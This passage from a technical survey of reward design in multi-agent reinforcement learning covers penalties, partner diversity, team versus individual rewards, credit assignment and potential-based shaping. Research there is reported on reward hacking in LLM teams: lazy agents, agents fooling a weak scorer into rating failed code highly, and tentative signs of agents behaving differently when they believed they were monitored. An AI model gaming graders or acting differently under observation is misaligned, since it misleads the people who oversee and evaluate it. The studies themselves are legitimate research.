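|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 20% | 25% | 5% | 20% |
| 40 | 5% | 25% | 1.25% | 23.75% |

The number of fines falls by 90% between the first row and the last, but this does not mean that the carrier has learned to obey. To reduce violations, the designer has to change the patrol's weights. Raising its reward for finding a violation from 4 to 10, or cutting its penalty for each check from 1 to 0.4, would lower the violation rate from 25% to 10%.

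The size of the fine still matters in two situations. If the fine is below 2, the carrier gains by cutting through even when it is caught, so it does so on every trip. If the patrol follows a fixed schedule instead of learning, a large enough fine stops violations. With checks on 20% of trips, any fine above 10 would make cutting through unprofitable. A fine tuned against a fixed patrol may therefore lose its effect once the patrol also learns.

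The result comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis's 1989 paper on crime, *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*. Tsebelis (1990) contrasted it with the usual economic account, in which a person weighs the gain from a crime against a given risk of punishment. He concluded that, under a wide range of conditions, harsher penalties don't affect how often people commit crimes in equilibrium. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, reached the same conclusion with two other models, one with more than two options per player and one in which both sides lack information about each other. He also discussed competing models that lead to different conclusions.

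With a third player, a harsher penalty can be counterproductive. Spengler (2012) analysed a game in which a briber may offer a bribe, an official may return the favour, and an inspector may investigate. A higher penalty on the briber reduced bribes but made the official more likely to return the favour, and the number of completed corrupt deals rose. A higher penalty on the official reduced the number of completed deals, even though the briber offered bribes more often.

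Critics doubt that the equilibrium describes real behaviour. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls Tsebelis's result misleading, particularly for tax evasion. It argues that the players' payoffs aren't independent and that random strategies don't show how rational players would act. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) points out that the standard solution relies on perfectly rational players who deliberately randomise to keep each other indifferent.

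Learning agents have no such purpose, and they may never settle at the equilibrium. As Tang and colleagues note, policy-gradient training can cycle in games other than the stag hunt. In the inspection game, the carrier's violation rate rises at a speed proportional to g − py, and the patrol's checking rate rises at a speed proportional to rx − k. With small, exact steps, the two rates circle the equilibrium without getting closer. If the fine is 10 and training starts with a violation rate of 35% and a checking rate of 20%, the violation rate swings between 15% and 35%, and the checking rate between about 14% and 26%.

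Violations still average 25% over a full cycle, so this kind of learning doesn't restore the effect of the fine. But the policy the designer gets depends on when training stops. A carrier saved at a low point in the cycle would appear to follow the rule, but further training would make it break the rule more often. With larger steps, the swings grow, and the agents may alternate between long stretches of obeying and violating.

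### Partners trained with different weights

Agents that reach a good equilibrium with their training partners may still fail with a new partner. Two Overcooked cooks trained together can develop a convention that a partner from another training run doesn't share, such as always passing ingredients across the same counter. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of training an agent to work well with partners it has never trained with. A common approach is to train a varied pool of partners, then train a final agent to play with all of them.

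If every partner in the pool learns from the same reward, the pool may lack whole kinds of behaviour. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are farther away. Every partner in a standard pool learned to make only onion soup, so the final agent did too. When its partner put tomatoes in a pot, the agent added onions, which made the soup worthless.

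Hidden-utility self-play trains pairs of agents in which one receives the task reward and the other receives a hidden reward. The hidden reward is a randomly weighted sum of events, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. The agents with hidden rewards then join the pool of training partners, and the final agent learns to maximise the task reward alongside them. It has to infer each partner's goal from that partner's behaviour.

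Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing is part of an equilibrium under some hidden reward. The theorem doesn't cover people who adapt to their partner. It also allows any reward function, whereas their method searches only weighted sums of a chosen list of events.

Random weights often produced nearly identical partners, as expected, since the same policy can remain best over a wide range of weights. Yu and colleagues therefore counted how often each event happened under each policy and kept a set of partners whose counts differed. Without this filter, the pool was larger, but the final agent did worse in two of the three kitchens tested. They also filled half of the pool with partners trained on the task reward, which helped in the hardest of those kitchens.

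With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, the final agent scored 278 in Distant Tomato, while three other agents trained on pools of the same size scored between 16 and 23. Its lead was smaller in onion-only kitchens, and when paired with models that imitate human players, it was clearly ahead in only one of three kitchens.

Yu and colleagues then recruited 60 volunteers, divided into five groups for five kitchens. When the volunteers played as they liked, they preferred the agent trained with hidden rewards. When they were told to score as highly as possible, the results varied by kitchen. In Many Orders, which has three pots and several recipes, pairs with this agent averaged 383, compared with 317 to 324 for pairs with the other agents, largely because this agent used a middle pot that the others tended to ignore. The four agents scored about the same in the two simplest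 kitchens. A pool built from different weights seems to help most in kitchens that allow several workable ways of cooking.

Powell and colleagues studied partners that share the task reward but learned with different weights on six added terms: placing an ingredient in a pot, picking up a dish, picking up a soup, and being close to the dishes, a pot or a soup. They chose ten sets of weights in each of four ways:

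- at random;
- by dividing each weight's range into ten intervals and using every interval once;
- by asking a language model, which saw the results of 41 earlier sets, for ten that were varied and likely to do well;
- by training a small neural network on the same 41 results and keeping the best of 1,000 random sets according to its predictions.

For each of ten sets of weights, one agent learned to cooperate with a varied population. The ten agents then acted as a committee, taking whichever action most of them chose. The baselines, a single agent and a committee of ten, used the usual weights throughout. The committee and the baselines all played with new partners trained under random weights. The table gives the average task reward in three kitchens.

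| Method | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, usual weights | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.9 |
| Committee, usual weights | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Committee, random weights | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Committee, language model's weights | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Committee, evenly spread weights | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Committee, weights chosen by prediction | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |

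The two best ways of choosing weights improved on the committee with the usual weights by 62% to 119%. Much of the advantage over a single agent comes from using a committee, which more than tripled the reward in Random3 with the weights unchanged. Hidden-utility self-play was compared as a single agent with committees of ten, so its low scores are not a fair measure of the method.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from variety. The prediction method produced the least varied weights, yet it had the highest score in two kitchens. Its average weights for placing ingredients, picking up dishes and picking up soups were between 9.5 and 9.7, out of a maximum of 10. Strong bonuses for these steps may simply have made the agents better at cooking. Powell and colleagues didn't test a committee of ten agents all trained with one such set of weights, which would have separated the two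 explanations.

The test partners were also quite similar to the partners the committee had trained for. Their weights applied to the same six events and came from the same range, and none was negative. The study covers three kitchens in one game and includes no human players, so it doesn't show how the committees would do with a partner with goals outside those six events.

### One policy for many weights

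A single agent can also learn to behave differently under different weights if it receives them as input. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) trains such agents in Overcooked with a method called Behavior Shaping. Both cooks always earn 1 for a delivered soup. Each cook also has its own weights for putting an onion in a pot, plating a soup and delivering it, drawn at random for each training episode. Someone using the trained agent can then set each weight to −1 ("Discourage"), 0 ("Neutral") or 1 ("Encourage").

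One of these controls covers both plating and delivering. When a person sets it to "Discourage", the agent loses 1 for plating a soup and another 1 for delivering it. The delivery also earns the agent 1, so it loses 1 overall when it serves a soup itself. If its human partner does both jobs, the agent earns 1. The agent therefore does best by helping with the cooking and leaving the serving to its partner.

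In the first of two experiments, 59 people played with this agent, its weights fixed at 0, and with another agent trained in the ordinary way, with copies of itself. Pairs with the new agent delivered significantly more soups in four of the five kitchens, so training on varied weights helped even when nobody used the controls. The exception was Forced Coordination, where one cook does all the potting, plating and serving while the other passes supplies. Changing the weights for those three jobs has little effect on how the supplier plays, and the supplier learns less when its partner has a reason to avoid cooking.

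In the second experiment, 116 people could choose the settings. After allowing for differences in score, they rated a partner they could control as more effective and more enjoyable than one whose settings they could see but not change. They also lowered their ratings of the controllable partner more when its behaviour didn't seem to match its settings. In three kitchens, participants tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although different settings would have scored at least as well. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people wanted a partner whose behaviour they could predict, and were willing to give up some reward for it.

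## Rewarding the team or the individual

The weight of a reward term sets how much an event is worth, but the designer must also decide which agents receive the reward. Rewarding only the agent that triggers the event may lead teammates to compete for the reward, while rewarding the whole team allows an agent to receive it without doing anything.

### One switch and two robots

Suppose one of two robots has to press a switch once per episode. The first press earns a bonus of 4, and each robot's trip to the switch incurs a penalty of 1. If both go, each arrives first half the time. The table shows each robot's expected reward under three ways of dividing the bonus and penalties.

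| Robots that go | Presser keeps the bonus | Bonus split, each pays for its own trip | Bonus and costs both split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| One | 3 for going, 0 for staying | 1 for going, 2 for staying | 1.5 each |
| Neither | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |

The team's total doesn't depend on the division. It is 2 if both go, 3 if one goes and 0 if neither does.

When the robot that does the pressing keeps the bonus, each robot gets more reward by going than by staying, whatever the other does. So both go, and the team wastes a trip.

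When the robots split only the bonus, each does best if the other goes to press the switch. Like the stag hunt, this game has two equilibria without randomising, but here one robot goes and the other stays. Two robots that run the same policy and see the same things can split up this way only by chance. In their equilibrium, each goes half the time, so nobody presses the switch in a quarter of episodes. With a smaller bonus of 1.5, half the bonus is less than the penalty for the trip, so neither robot goes, even though a press would leave the team 0.5 better off.

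When the robots split everything, each receives the most reward if exactly one goes, so neither has a reason to race or shirk. Credit assignment is still a problem because the robot that stays behind also receives 1.5.

### Mixing individual and team rewards

A designer can also choose a point between the first and last of these schemes. If ρᵢ is the reward agent i earns itself and ρ̄ is the team's average, the agent receives

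rᵢ = (1 − m)ρᵢ + mρ̄

At m = 0, each agent keeps what it earns, and at m = 1, all agents receive the same amount. Changing m does not change the team's total. In the switch example, when one robot is going, the other earns 1 by going too and 1.5m by staying. Once m is above 2/3, staying earns more, so the race stops.

In a team of n agents, each agent keeps a share 1 − m + m/n of its own reward and receives m/n of each teammate's. With five agents, m = 0.3 gives an agent 76% of its own reward and 6% of each teammate's. At m = 0.8, the shares are 36% and 16%.

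OpenAI used this formula to train OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. Each of its five agents controlled one character, called a hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls m "team spirit" and lists the reward terms, some of which go to every hero and some only to the hero responsible. For example, every hero gets 3 when the team destroys a second-tier tower, while a hero that dies gets −1. Ignoring adjustments for the enemy's rewards and the time in the game, a tower offsets three of a hero's own deaths when m = 0. When m = 1, the five heroes share the penalty for a death, so each loses 0.2 and a tower offsets 15 deaths. Raising m therefore gives team terms more weight relative to individual ones, even if every listed weight stays the same.

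OpenAI wanted agents that served the whole team, which corresponds to m = 1, but found that lower values gave clearer feedback early in training. An agent learning to fight gets a noisy signal if its reward also depends on what four teammates are doing. In short test runs, m = 0 worked best at the start, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. OpenAI expected m = 1 to be best later, but these runs were too short to test that.

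In the original ten-month run, OpenAI eventually raised team spirit to 1. In a second run of about two months, team spirit started at 0.3 and rose gradually to 0.8 from day 13. OpenAI had planned to raise it to 1, but the agents matched the original system's skill first. OpenAI also tried drawing team spirit at random from four values for each game and telling the agents which one applied, but soon dropped this because it didn't seem to help.

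### Learning how much to share

With a single m, every agent shares equally with all its teammates. In *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues used a more general scheme in which each agent has a separate weight for every other agent that sets how much of its reward or loss it passes on to that agent. Training adjusts these weights to improve a global objective that the designer chooses.

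Their simplest test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose a level of cooperation x between 0 and 1. Player 1's loss is x₁² + (1 − x₂)², and player 2's is the same with the roles reversed. Without sharing, both choose 0 and lose 1 each. With equal sharing, both choose 1/2 and lose 0.5 each.

Sharing can't produce every outcome, however. If the players must keep or pass on every part of their losses, some sharing weights lead both to choose less than 1/2 and others lead both to choose more, but none lead one player to choose less and the other more. Kwon and colleagues prove that sharing can produce any pair of choices if the players may ignore part of their losses.

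They also tested a small traffic network with four drivers, where adding a road raises the average commute from 65 to 80 minutes if each driver minimises its own travel time. The learned weights reduced whichever global objective the designers chose, such as emissions or inequality between drivers. Training on commute time and inequality together led to shorter commutes than training on commute time alone.

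When all agents receive the same reward, reward sharing has no effect, because any weighted average of identical rewards is that same reward. So reward sharing can settle conflicts between agents, but it can't correct a flawed reward that the whole team receives.

### Separate policies for the two rewards

Individual rewards can speed up learning even when they conflict with the team's goal. *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called Individual Reward Assisted Team Policy Learning (IRAT), which trains two policies for each agent. The individual policy learns from frequent individual rewards and acts in the environment during training. The team policy learns from the same experience but is trained to maximise only the sparse team reward. After training, the agents use the team policy.

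Two penalties keep the policies from differing too much. One pulls the team policy towards the individual policy and weakens during training, so the team policy learns basic skills first. The other pulls the individual policy towards the team policy and strengthens during training, so the agents increasingly gather experience that is useful to the team. IRAT also limits updates to the individual policy that would widen an already large difference between the two.

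Wang and colleagues compared IRAT with training on either reward alone, training on their sum and several other combinations. Three small games differed in how well the individual rewards matched the team's goal:

- **Useful:** Five predators chase two prey. A predator earns 5 for hitting a prey, and the team earns 20 when at least two hit the same one. Training on the team reward alone hardly worked, and training on individual rewards alone worked well, but IRAT did best.
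- **Misleading:** Four agents look for two landmarks, each of which needs two agents to discover it. Agents lose reward according to their distance from the nearest undiscovered landmark. Finding one landmark therefore brings a sudden penalty for being far from the other. The other methods found at most one landmark per episode, while IRAT learned to go further.
- **Conflicting:** Three agents must reach a landmark together, but it is so small that they have to collide. The individual rewards encourage them to avoid collisions. IRAT earned much more team reward than the other methods, and less individual reward than agents trained on that alone.

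In a harder test, the agents played five-a-side football. Individual rewards covered positioning, passing, shooting and keeping the ball, while the team reward depended only on goals. Agents trained on individual rewards alone improved quickly, but after about 15 million steps they scored fewer goals as they found better ways to collect those rewards. IRAT reached six goals per game within 5 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 20 million. By the end of training, at 50 million steps, agents trained only on goals had caught up with IRAT, but agents trained on the sum of both rewards had not. This suggests that the individual rewards helped them at first and later hindered them.

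### Rewarding each agent's contribution

A difference reward pays an agent the team's result minus the result the team would have had without it:

Dᵢ = G(whole team) − G(team without agent i)

In the switch example, if one robot goes, it receives 3 − 0 = 3 and the other receives 3 − 3 = 0. If both go, the team's result is 2, but it would have been 3 if either had stayed behind, so each receives 2 − 3 = −1. The reward therefore discourages both racing and waiting for a share of someone else's bonus. An agent too weak to help lift an item would also receive nothing for trying.

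Mannion, Duggan and Howley, in *Analysing the Effects of Reward Shaping in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, prove that an agent's actions in any given state have the same order under difference rewards as under the team reward. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's current action, so it lowers the reward for every action by the same amount.

This argument compares rewards at one step. Over a longer task, an agent's earlier actions can affect how well its teammates would manage without it. An agent could then raise its later difference rewards by making its teammates more dependent on it, for instance by moving a tool out of their reach.

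Difference rewards also require an estimate of something that didn't happen. The designer needs a simulator or a model that can recompute the team's result with the agent removed, or with a default action in place of its own. And they don't make a sparse reward any more frequent. (Methods that redistribute a team reward over time deal with the separate question of which step earned it.)

The individual rewards also may not add up to the value of the team's result. If two hunters make a capture worth 10 that would fail if either were absent, each receives 10, for a total of 20. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join the team, which gives each hunter 5. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies this idea to teams of language models, with a reward that combines shared accuracy, individual contribution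 and the quality of tool use.

### Changing the goal or reducing the noise

Some ways of dividing a reward change what agents are trained to do, while others only make the training signal less noisy. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) separates these effects in a system where several language models answer a question and a router selects one answer. Only the selected answer earns a reward.

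Suppose the router selects the first model's answer 80% of the time and both models are right. Removing the first model would change nothing, so its contribution is 0. But if only the selected model is rewarded, the first model earns 0.8 on average. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this rule trains a model to earn reward by being selected, even at its competitors' expense. The robots race for the switch for the same reason.

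Giving every model the team's reward trains it towards the right goal on average, but it also adds noise to each model's updates, because the reward varies with the other models' answers. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that subtracting from this reward any estimate that doesn't depend on the model's own answer leaves the average update unchanged. A contribution-based reward built this way can therefore help only by reducing the noise.

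The benefit of rewarding each model for its estimated contribution should grow with the size of the team, and experiments on school maths problems are consistent with this. With three models, the choice of reward made no clear difference. With nine, models trained on their estimated contribution beat models trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At one learning rate, 4 of 10 models trained on the shared reward ended up clearly worse than before training, compared with none of the models rewarded for their contribution. However, the router in this test selected answers at random, which removed any reason to compete, and rewarding only the selected model did nearly as well as rewarding contribution.

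A poor estimate of an agent's contribution can add more noise than it removes. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a team in which several agents each report on one region of an image and another combines their findings. Rewarding each regional agent according to how much worse the final report was without its input gave slightly worse clinical results than a shared reward.

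### Lazy agents

Both a shared reward, which is often blamed, and the way an algorithm processes the reward can cause one agent to do most of the work. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists this imbalance as one of five recurring forms of reward hacking in teams of language models.

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of agents in which one plans and the other carries out the reasoning. Both learn from a single reward for the final answer. The researchers measured an agent's influence by hiding its message from the model and checking how much the predictions for the next message changed. After training, the reasoning agent had much less influence than the planner, and often returned blank messages or copied the planner's. The pair's score on a set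 of maths problems fell from 75.0 before training to 74.4. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised it to 75.6.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to a step in the algorithm that divides each conversation's update by its number of turns. If a short and a long conversation earn the same reward, each turn in the short one usually gets a larger update. Conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter early in training, so the algorithm reinforced them more strongly. Removing the division reduced laziness but didn't eliminate it. Their full method also rewards steps that influence what comes next.

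### Dividing a flawed team reward

Careful credit assignment doesn't correct a flawed team reward. In the StarCraft battles where agents let enemy shields recover, an agent that kept damaging the shields did increase the team's reward, so a difference reward would have rewarded it for doing so. But how the team reward is divided among agents could still affect how quickly they discover such exploits, or whether they do at all.

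There is little direct evidence on this. In *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, Park reports a small test that deserves limited weight because it was one student's Stanford course project. Three language models worked together on programming problems, and a smaller model scored their conversation and code from 0 to 1. The scorer never saw the tests that showed whether the code worked. Park trained teams with three ways of dividing the score, with five runs each, and evaluated them on 50 new problems.

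| Each agent's reward | Average score from the smaller model | Problems solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's score | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| A separate grade from the smaller model | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| The change in the team's score due to its contribution | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

A single agent had a gap of 0.16. The scorer was easy to fool, giving failed programs 0.61 on average and working ones 0.73. Under the contribution rule, the gap shrank from 0.10 to 0.03 in the second half of training, so agents didn't simply take longer to find the same exploit. But that rule still rewards an agent for making bad code look convincing, and Park's experiment doesn't show why the agents did this less.

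Park also replaced one trained agent at a time with an untrained copy. The team's score barely changed, which Park takes as evidence of little free-riding, but it could also mean that no single agent's training mattered much. The experiment used only one pair of models and one type of task. In the same project, agents seemed to behave differently depending on whether they believed they were being monitored. That difference looked clear halfway through training but didn't hold up with longer training and more runs.

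## Extra rewards that leave the task unchanged

An ordinary bonus can change which behaviour earns the most reward, and giving it only once limits this effect but doesn't rule it out. Potential-based shaping prevents it by assigning every state a number, called its potential, and giving the agents the change in potential as a reward at each step. The agents gain reward when they move to a state with higher potential and lose that reward when they move back, so the extra rewards over a whole episode add up to an amount they can't influence.

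### Paying for changes in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced the method for a single agent. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, the added reward for moving from s to the next state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Any function of the state will do as a potential. It could rise as a robot gets closer to its destination, for instance, or as a team completes more subgoals.

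In an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The same happens to the potential of every later state except the last, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect where the episode starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. In a task that never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards zero, so the result is the same if the potential is bounded.

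Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent walks in a circle through places A, B and C, which have potentials of 0, 5 and 10.

| Move | Added reward | Value at the start of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4 | 3.6 |
| C to A | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −8.1 |
| *Full circle* | | *0* |

If the designer rewarded the first two moves and left out the deduction for the third, each circle would earn 8.1. The reward for the simulated bicycle that circled its destination lacked a similar deduction. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known shaping failures to rewards that aren't potential-based.

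The Overcooked bonuses can be rewritten in this form. Ignoring discounting, let each ingredient in a pot add 3 to the kitchen's potential, a plate in use add 3, and a soup that a cook has picked up add 5. A finished three-ingredient soup on the counter then accounts for 17. Delivering the soup removes it from the kitchen, so the cooks lose 17 when they earn the 20 for delivery.

| Behaviour | Task reward | With ordinary bonuses | With potential-based rewards |
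|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver one soup | 20 | 37 | 20 |
| Make three soups and leave them on the counter | 0 | 51 | 0 |
| Deliver three soups | 60 | 111 | 60 |

The cooks still receive 17 of the 20 points before they deliver anything, which is the help shaping is meant to give. But they lose those points if they never deliver, because the potential resets to zero when the episode ends.

Multiplying F by a weight w gives γ·wΦ(s′) − wΦ(s), which is the same formula with wΦ as the potential. The guarantee therefore holds for any fixed weight, including large or negative ones. Unlike an ordinary bonus, a potential-based reward has no threshold weight at which the best policy switches.

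The weight still affects learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial value estimates include the potential. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess of each state's value. A good guess reduces the exploration needed, but the agent has to unlearn a bad one, which probably takes longer when a large weight has exaggerated it.

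### Discounting and the end of an episode

The terms cancel only if the shaping formula uses the same discount factor as the learning algorithm. Suppose the agent in the circle discounts by 0.9 per step, but the designer uses the undiscounted difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward. A circle from A is then worth 5 + 0.9 × 5 − 0.81 × 10 = 1.4, because the penalty comes last and is discounted most. Circling again yields a net reward, which grows with the shaping weight.

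The final state also needs a potential of zero, however the episode ends. In the exit example with a penalty of h = 10 per hit, suppose the designer gives every position on the long route a potential of 20 and the starting position a potential of 0. A team that takes the long route gains 20 when it enters the route and loses 20 when it leaves the building, so its return is still 7.9. A team that enters the route and waits there should also lose the 20 when time runs out, for a return of −5. If the program stops at the time limit without deducting the 20, waiting returns 15, which is more than the 7.9 for leaving.

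In an undiscounted task, all final states could have the same nonzero potential, because this would add the same amount to every return. With discounting, a positive final potential would be worth more in a short episode than in a long one, so it would reward the agents for finishing early in any way they could.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that no other form of added reward is safe in general. A reward that isn't a difference of potentials may make a worse policy score highest, and the designer can't rule this out without knowing more about the environment. Some other bonuses are still harmless. In the exit example, a bonus below 0.2 for pressing the switch didn't change the best policy, but the designer could know this only by working out how much reward a press loses.

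### Several agents

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to several agents learning at the same time. When the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping changes the return of every policy agent i could choose by the same amount, −Φᵢ(s₀), where Φᵢ is that agent's potential. Shaping therefore doesn't change whether the agent can gain by switching policies. This holds for every agent, so the shaped game has exactly the same Nash equilibria as the original. The agents can have different potentials, and some can have none.

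Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, gave a different proof of the same result. Their theorem covers general-sum games, in which the players' interests may coincide, conflict or partly do both. They also proved the converse, that any added reward without the potential-based form may change the equilibria of some game.

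This guarantee is weaker for a team than for a single agent. A single agent using Q-learning in a small task will eventually find the best policy, so a bad potential only slows learning. Several agents may settle on any of the game's equilibria, and the potential affects which one they reach by changing what they try early in training.

Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a small two-agent game. The first agent's opening move leads either to a safe state, with a reward of 9, or to a risky one, where each agent chooses a or b. They earn 10 if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't. Playing safe is an equilibrium, and so is taking the risk and matching on either letter. Mismatching isn't, because the first agent would do better by playing safe. The researchers ran each version of the game below 100 times, with 100,000 episodes per run.

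| Added reward | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Agents took the risk and matched 72% of the time |
| Potential of 5 at the start, 10 in the risky state, 15 after a match | They matched 100% of the time |
| Potential of 5 at the start, 10 in the risky state, 15 after a mismatch | They never matched and played safe |
| Ordinary bonuses of 5, 10 and 30 for the start, the risky state and a mismatch | They learned to mismatch |

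The ordinary bonuses changed the game by making a mismatch the most rewarding outcome. Excluding the 5 that every episode earns, a mismatch now earned −10 + 10 + 30 = 30, compared with 20 for a match and 9 for playing safe. The potential that favoured a mismatch couldn't change the game this way, because the agents had to give back the reward it added. It still led them away from the best outcome, a match, probably because it drew them into mismatches early on, so the first agent learned to avoid the risky state before the pair had learned to match there.

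Agents trained with the bad potential stabilized after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for agents without shaping. A designer who judged the potential by how quickly training stabilized would have preferred it to no shaping. These agents lose only one point per episode here because the safe reward is nearly as high as the best one, but the theorem doesn't limit the loss in other games.

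A potential can steer agents only through the states between the start and the end. The one-step stag hunt ends once both hunters have chosen, so each receives the same extra reward, −Φᵢ(s₀), whatever they do. The potential therefore doesn't change how often the partner must choose stag for hunting it to be worthwhile. Changing that threshold requires changing the payoffs, as reward randomisation does.

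### Spreading a late reward over steps and agents

Writing a good potential takes knowledge of the task, so several newer methods try to learn the extra rewards from data instead. *TAR2* (Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, 2025) divides a single end-of-episode team reward among the steps and the agents. One set of weights splits the reward across steps, and another splits each step's share among the agents. Each set adds up to 1. If a team earns 10 and the second step has a weight of 0.6, that step receives 6. If the two agents' weights at that step are 0.75 and 0.25, one agent gets 4.5 and the other gets 1.5.

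A neural network produces the weights after the episode is over. It takes in what every agent observed and did, together with how the episode ended. It is trained so that its predicted rewards add up to the reward the team received. It also learns to predict each agent's actions, which helps it represent cause and effect.

Kapoor and colleagues claim that any policy best under the new rewards is also best under the original reward, and that each agent's policy-gradient updates keep their original direction. To prove the first claim, they assume no discounting and present the added reward as a difference of potentials. An agent's potential at a given step is the total share of the team reward it has received so far.

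This isn't a potential in the sense that the earlier theorems require, because it depends on how the episode turns out as well as on the current state, and at the end it equals the agent's whole share of the team reward instead of zero. The added rewards therefore add up to that share instead of canceling, and the share can depend on what the agent does.

The method adds each agent's share of the team reward to the team reward itself. If an agent's share were always half, this would only rescale its reward. But suppose the agent can help the team earn either 10, of which it receives 50%, or 9, of which it receives 80%. It gets 10 + 5 = 15 for the first option and 9 + 7.2 = 16.2 for the second, so its reward is higher for the option that is worse for the team. The example also counts against the second claim, because multiplying the reward by a factor that varies between episodes can reverse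 the direction of an update. Both claims are safer for the team as a whole, because the agents' shares always add up to the team reward.

*Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a revised version of the work by Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, raises the related concern that methods that make the distributed rewards add up to the team reward have guarantees that depend on how accurately a learned model predicts that reward.

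Kapoor and colleagues tested the first version on three football tasks and three battles in SMACLite, a lightweight version of the StarCraft benchmark, holding back all rewards until the end of each episode. Their agents reached higher returns than agents trained with an even split or with earlier learned methods. In football, they matched or beat agents that received rewards at every step. But the comparison uses reward per agent, not the share of games won, and StarCraft agents have sometimes raised one while lowering the other.

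### Keeping the extra rewards separate

Another way to protect the task reward is to add nothing to it. *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias* (Yang, Meyer and de Nijs, 2025) describes a method called MATE, which gives each agent a separate policy for every reward. One policy learns from the sparse task reward, and each of the others learns from one assistance reward, such as damage dealt. At every step, a controller chooses which policy acts. The controller learns from the task reward alone, so it isn't rewarded for using a policy that doesn't help with the task.

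All the policies learn from the same experience, whichever policy produced it, so when the damage policy happens to win, the task policy learns from that win too. The rewards are never added together, so the designer doesn't have to decide how much damage should count as much as a win, and an assistance reward can be any size. Each agent needs two more policies than there are assistance rewards.

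Yang and colleagues tested MATE on a StarCraft battle between two teams of three marines. The task reward was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The assistance reward counted only damage dealt, so it gave agents no reason to protect themselves. Agents trained on the damage reward alone won about half their battles, as did agents trained on a sum of the two rewards, with or without tuned weights. Agents could not learn from the win reward alone because it was too sparse. MATE won nearly every battle with both of its base algorithms. IRAT, which also trains separate policies for the two kinds of reward, matched MATE on the one algorithm where they were compared.

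This result comes from one small battle, reported in a three-page paper. Yang and colleagues state that MATE converges to the optimal policy when it uses an algorithm such as Q-learning with a table of values, but they don't include the proof. The claim would need further conditions for agents that learn separately, since Devlin and Kudenko's agents without shaping rewards used that kind of algorithm and still missed the best joint policy 28% of the time.

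### Learning a reward from rankings

*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) replaces the sparse reward entirely with one learned by a neural network. Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the agents practise with the current learned reward and store short stretches of their behaviour. In the second, the network is trained on pairs of these stretches so that the one that earned more of the original reward also gets the higher total learned reward.

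If the learned and original rewards rank all possible episodes in the same order for each agent, whatever fixed policies the other agents follow, then each agent has the same best responses under both rewards. The game therefore keeps the same Nash equilibria. Abboud and Gal prove this for environments without randomness.

The restriction matters because a ranking doesn't show how much better one episode is than another. Suppose three outcomes have true returns of 0, 6 and 10, and the learned reward gives them 0, 1 and 10, which preserves their order. If an agent must choose between a certain 6 and an even chance of 0 or 10, the certain outcome has the higher expected return under the true reward (6 against 5), but the gamble has the higher expected return under the learned reward (5 against 1). Partners can also be a source of randomness. The proof treats their policies as deterministic,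 so it doesn't cover equilibria in which players randomise, such as the one in the inspection game.

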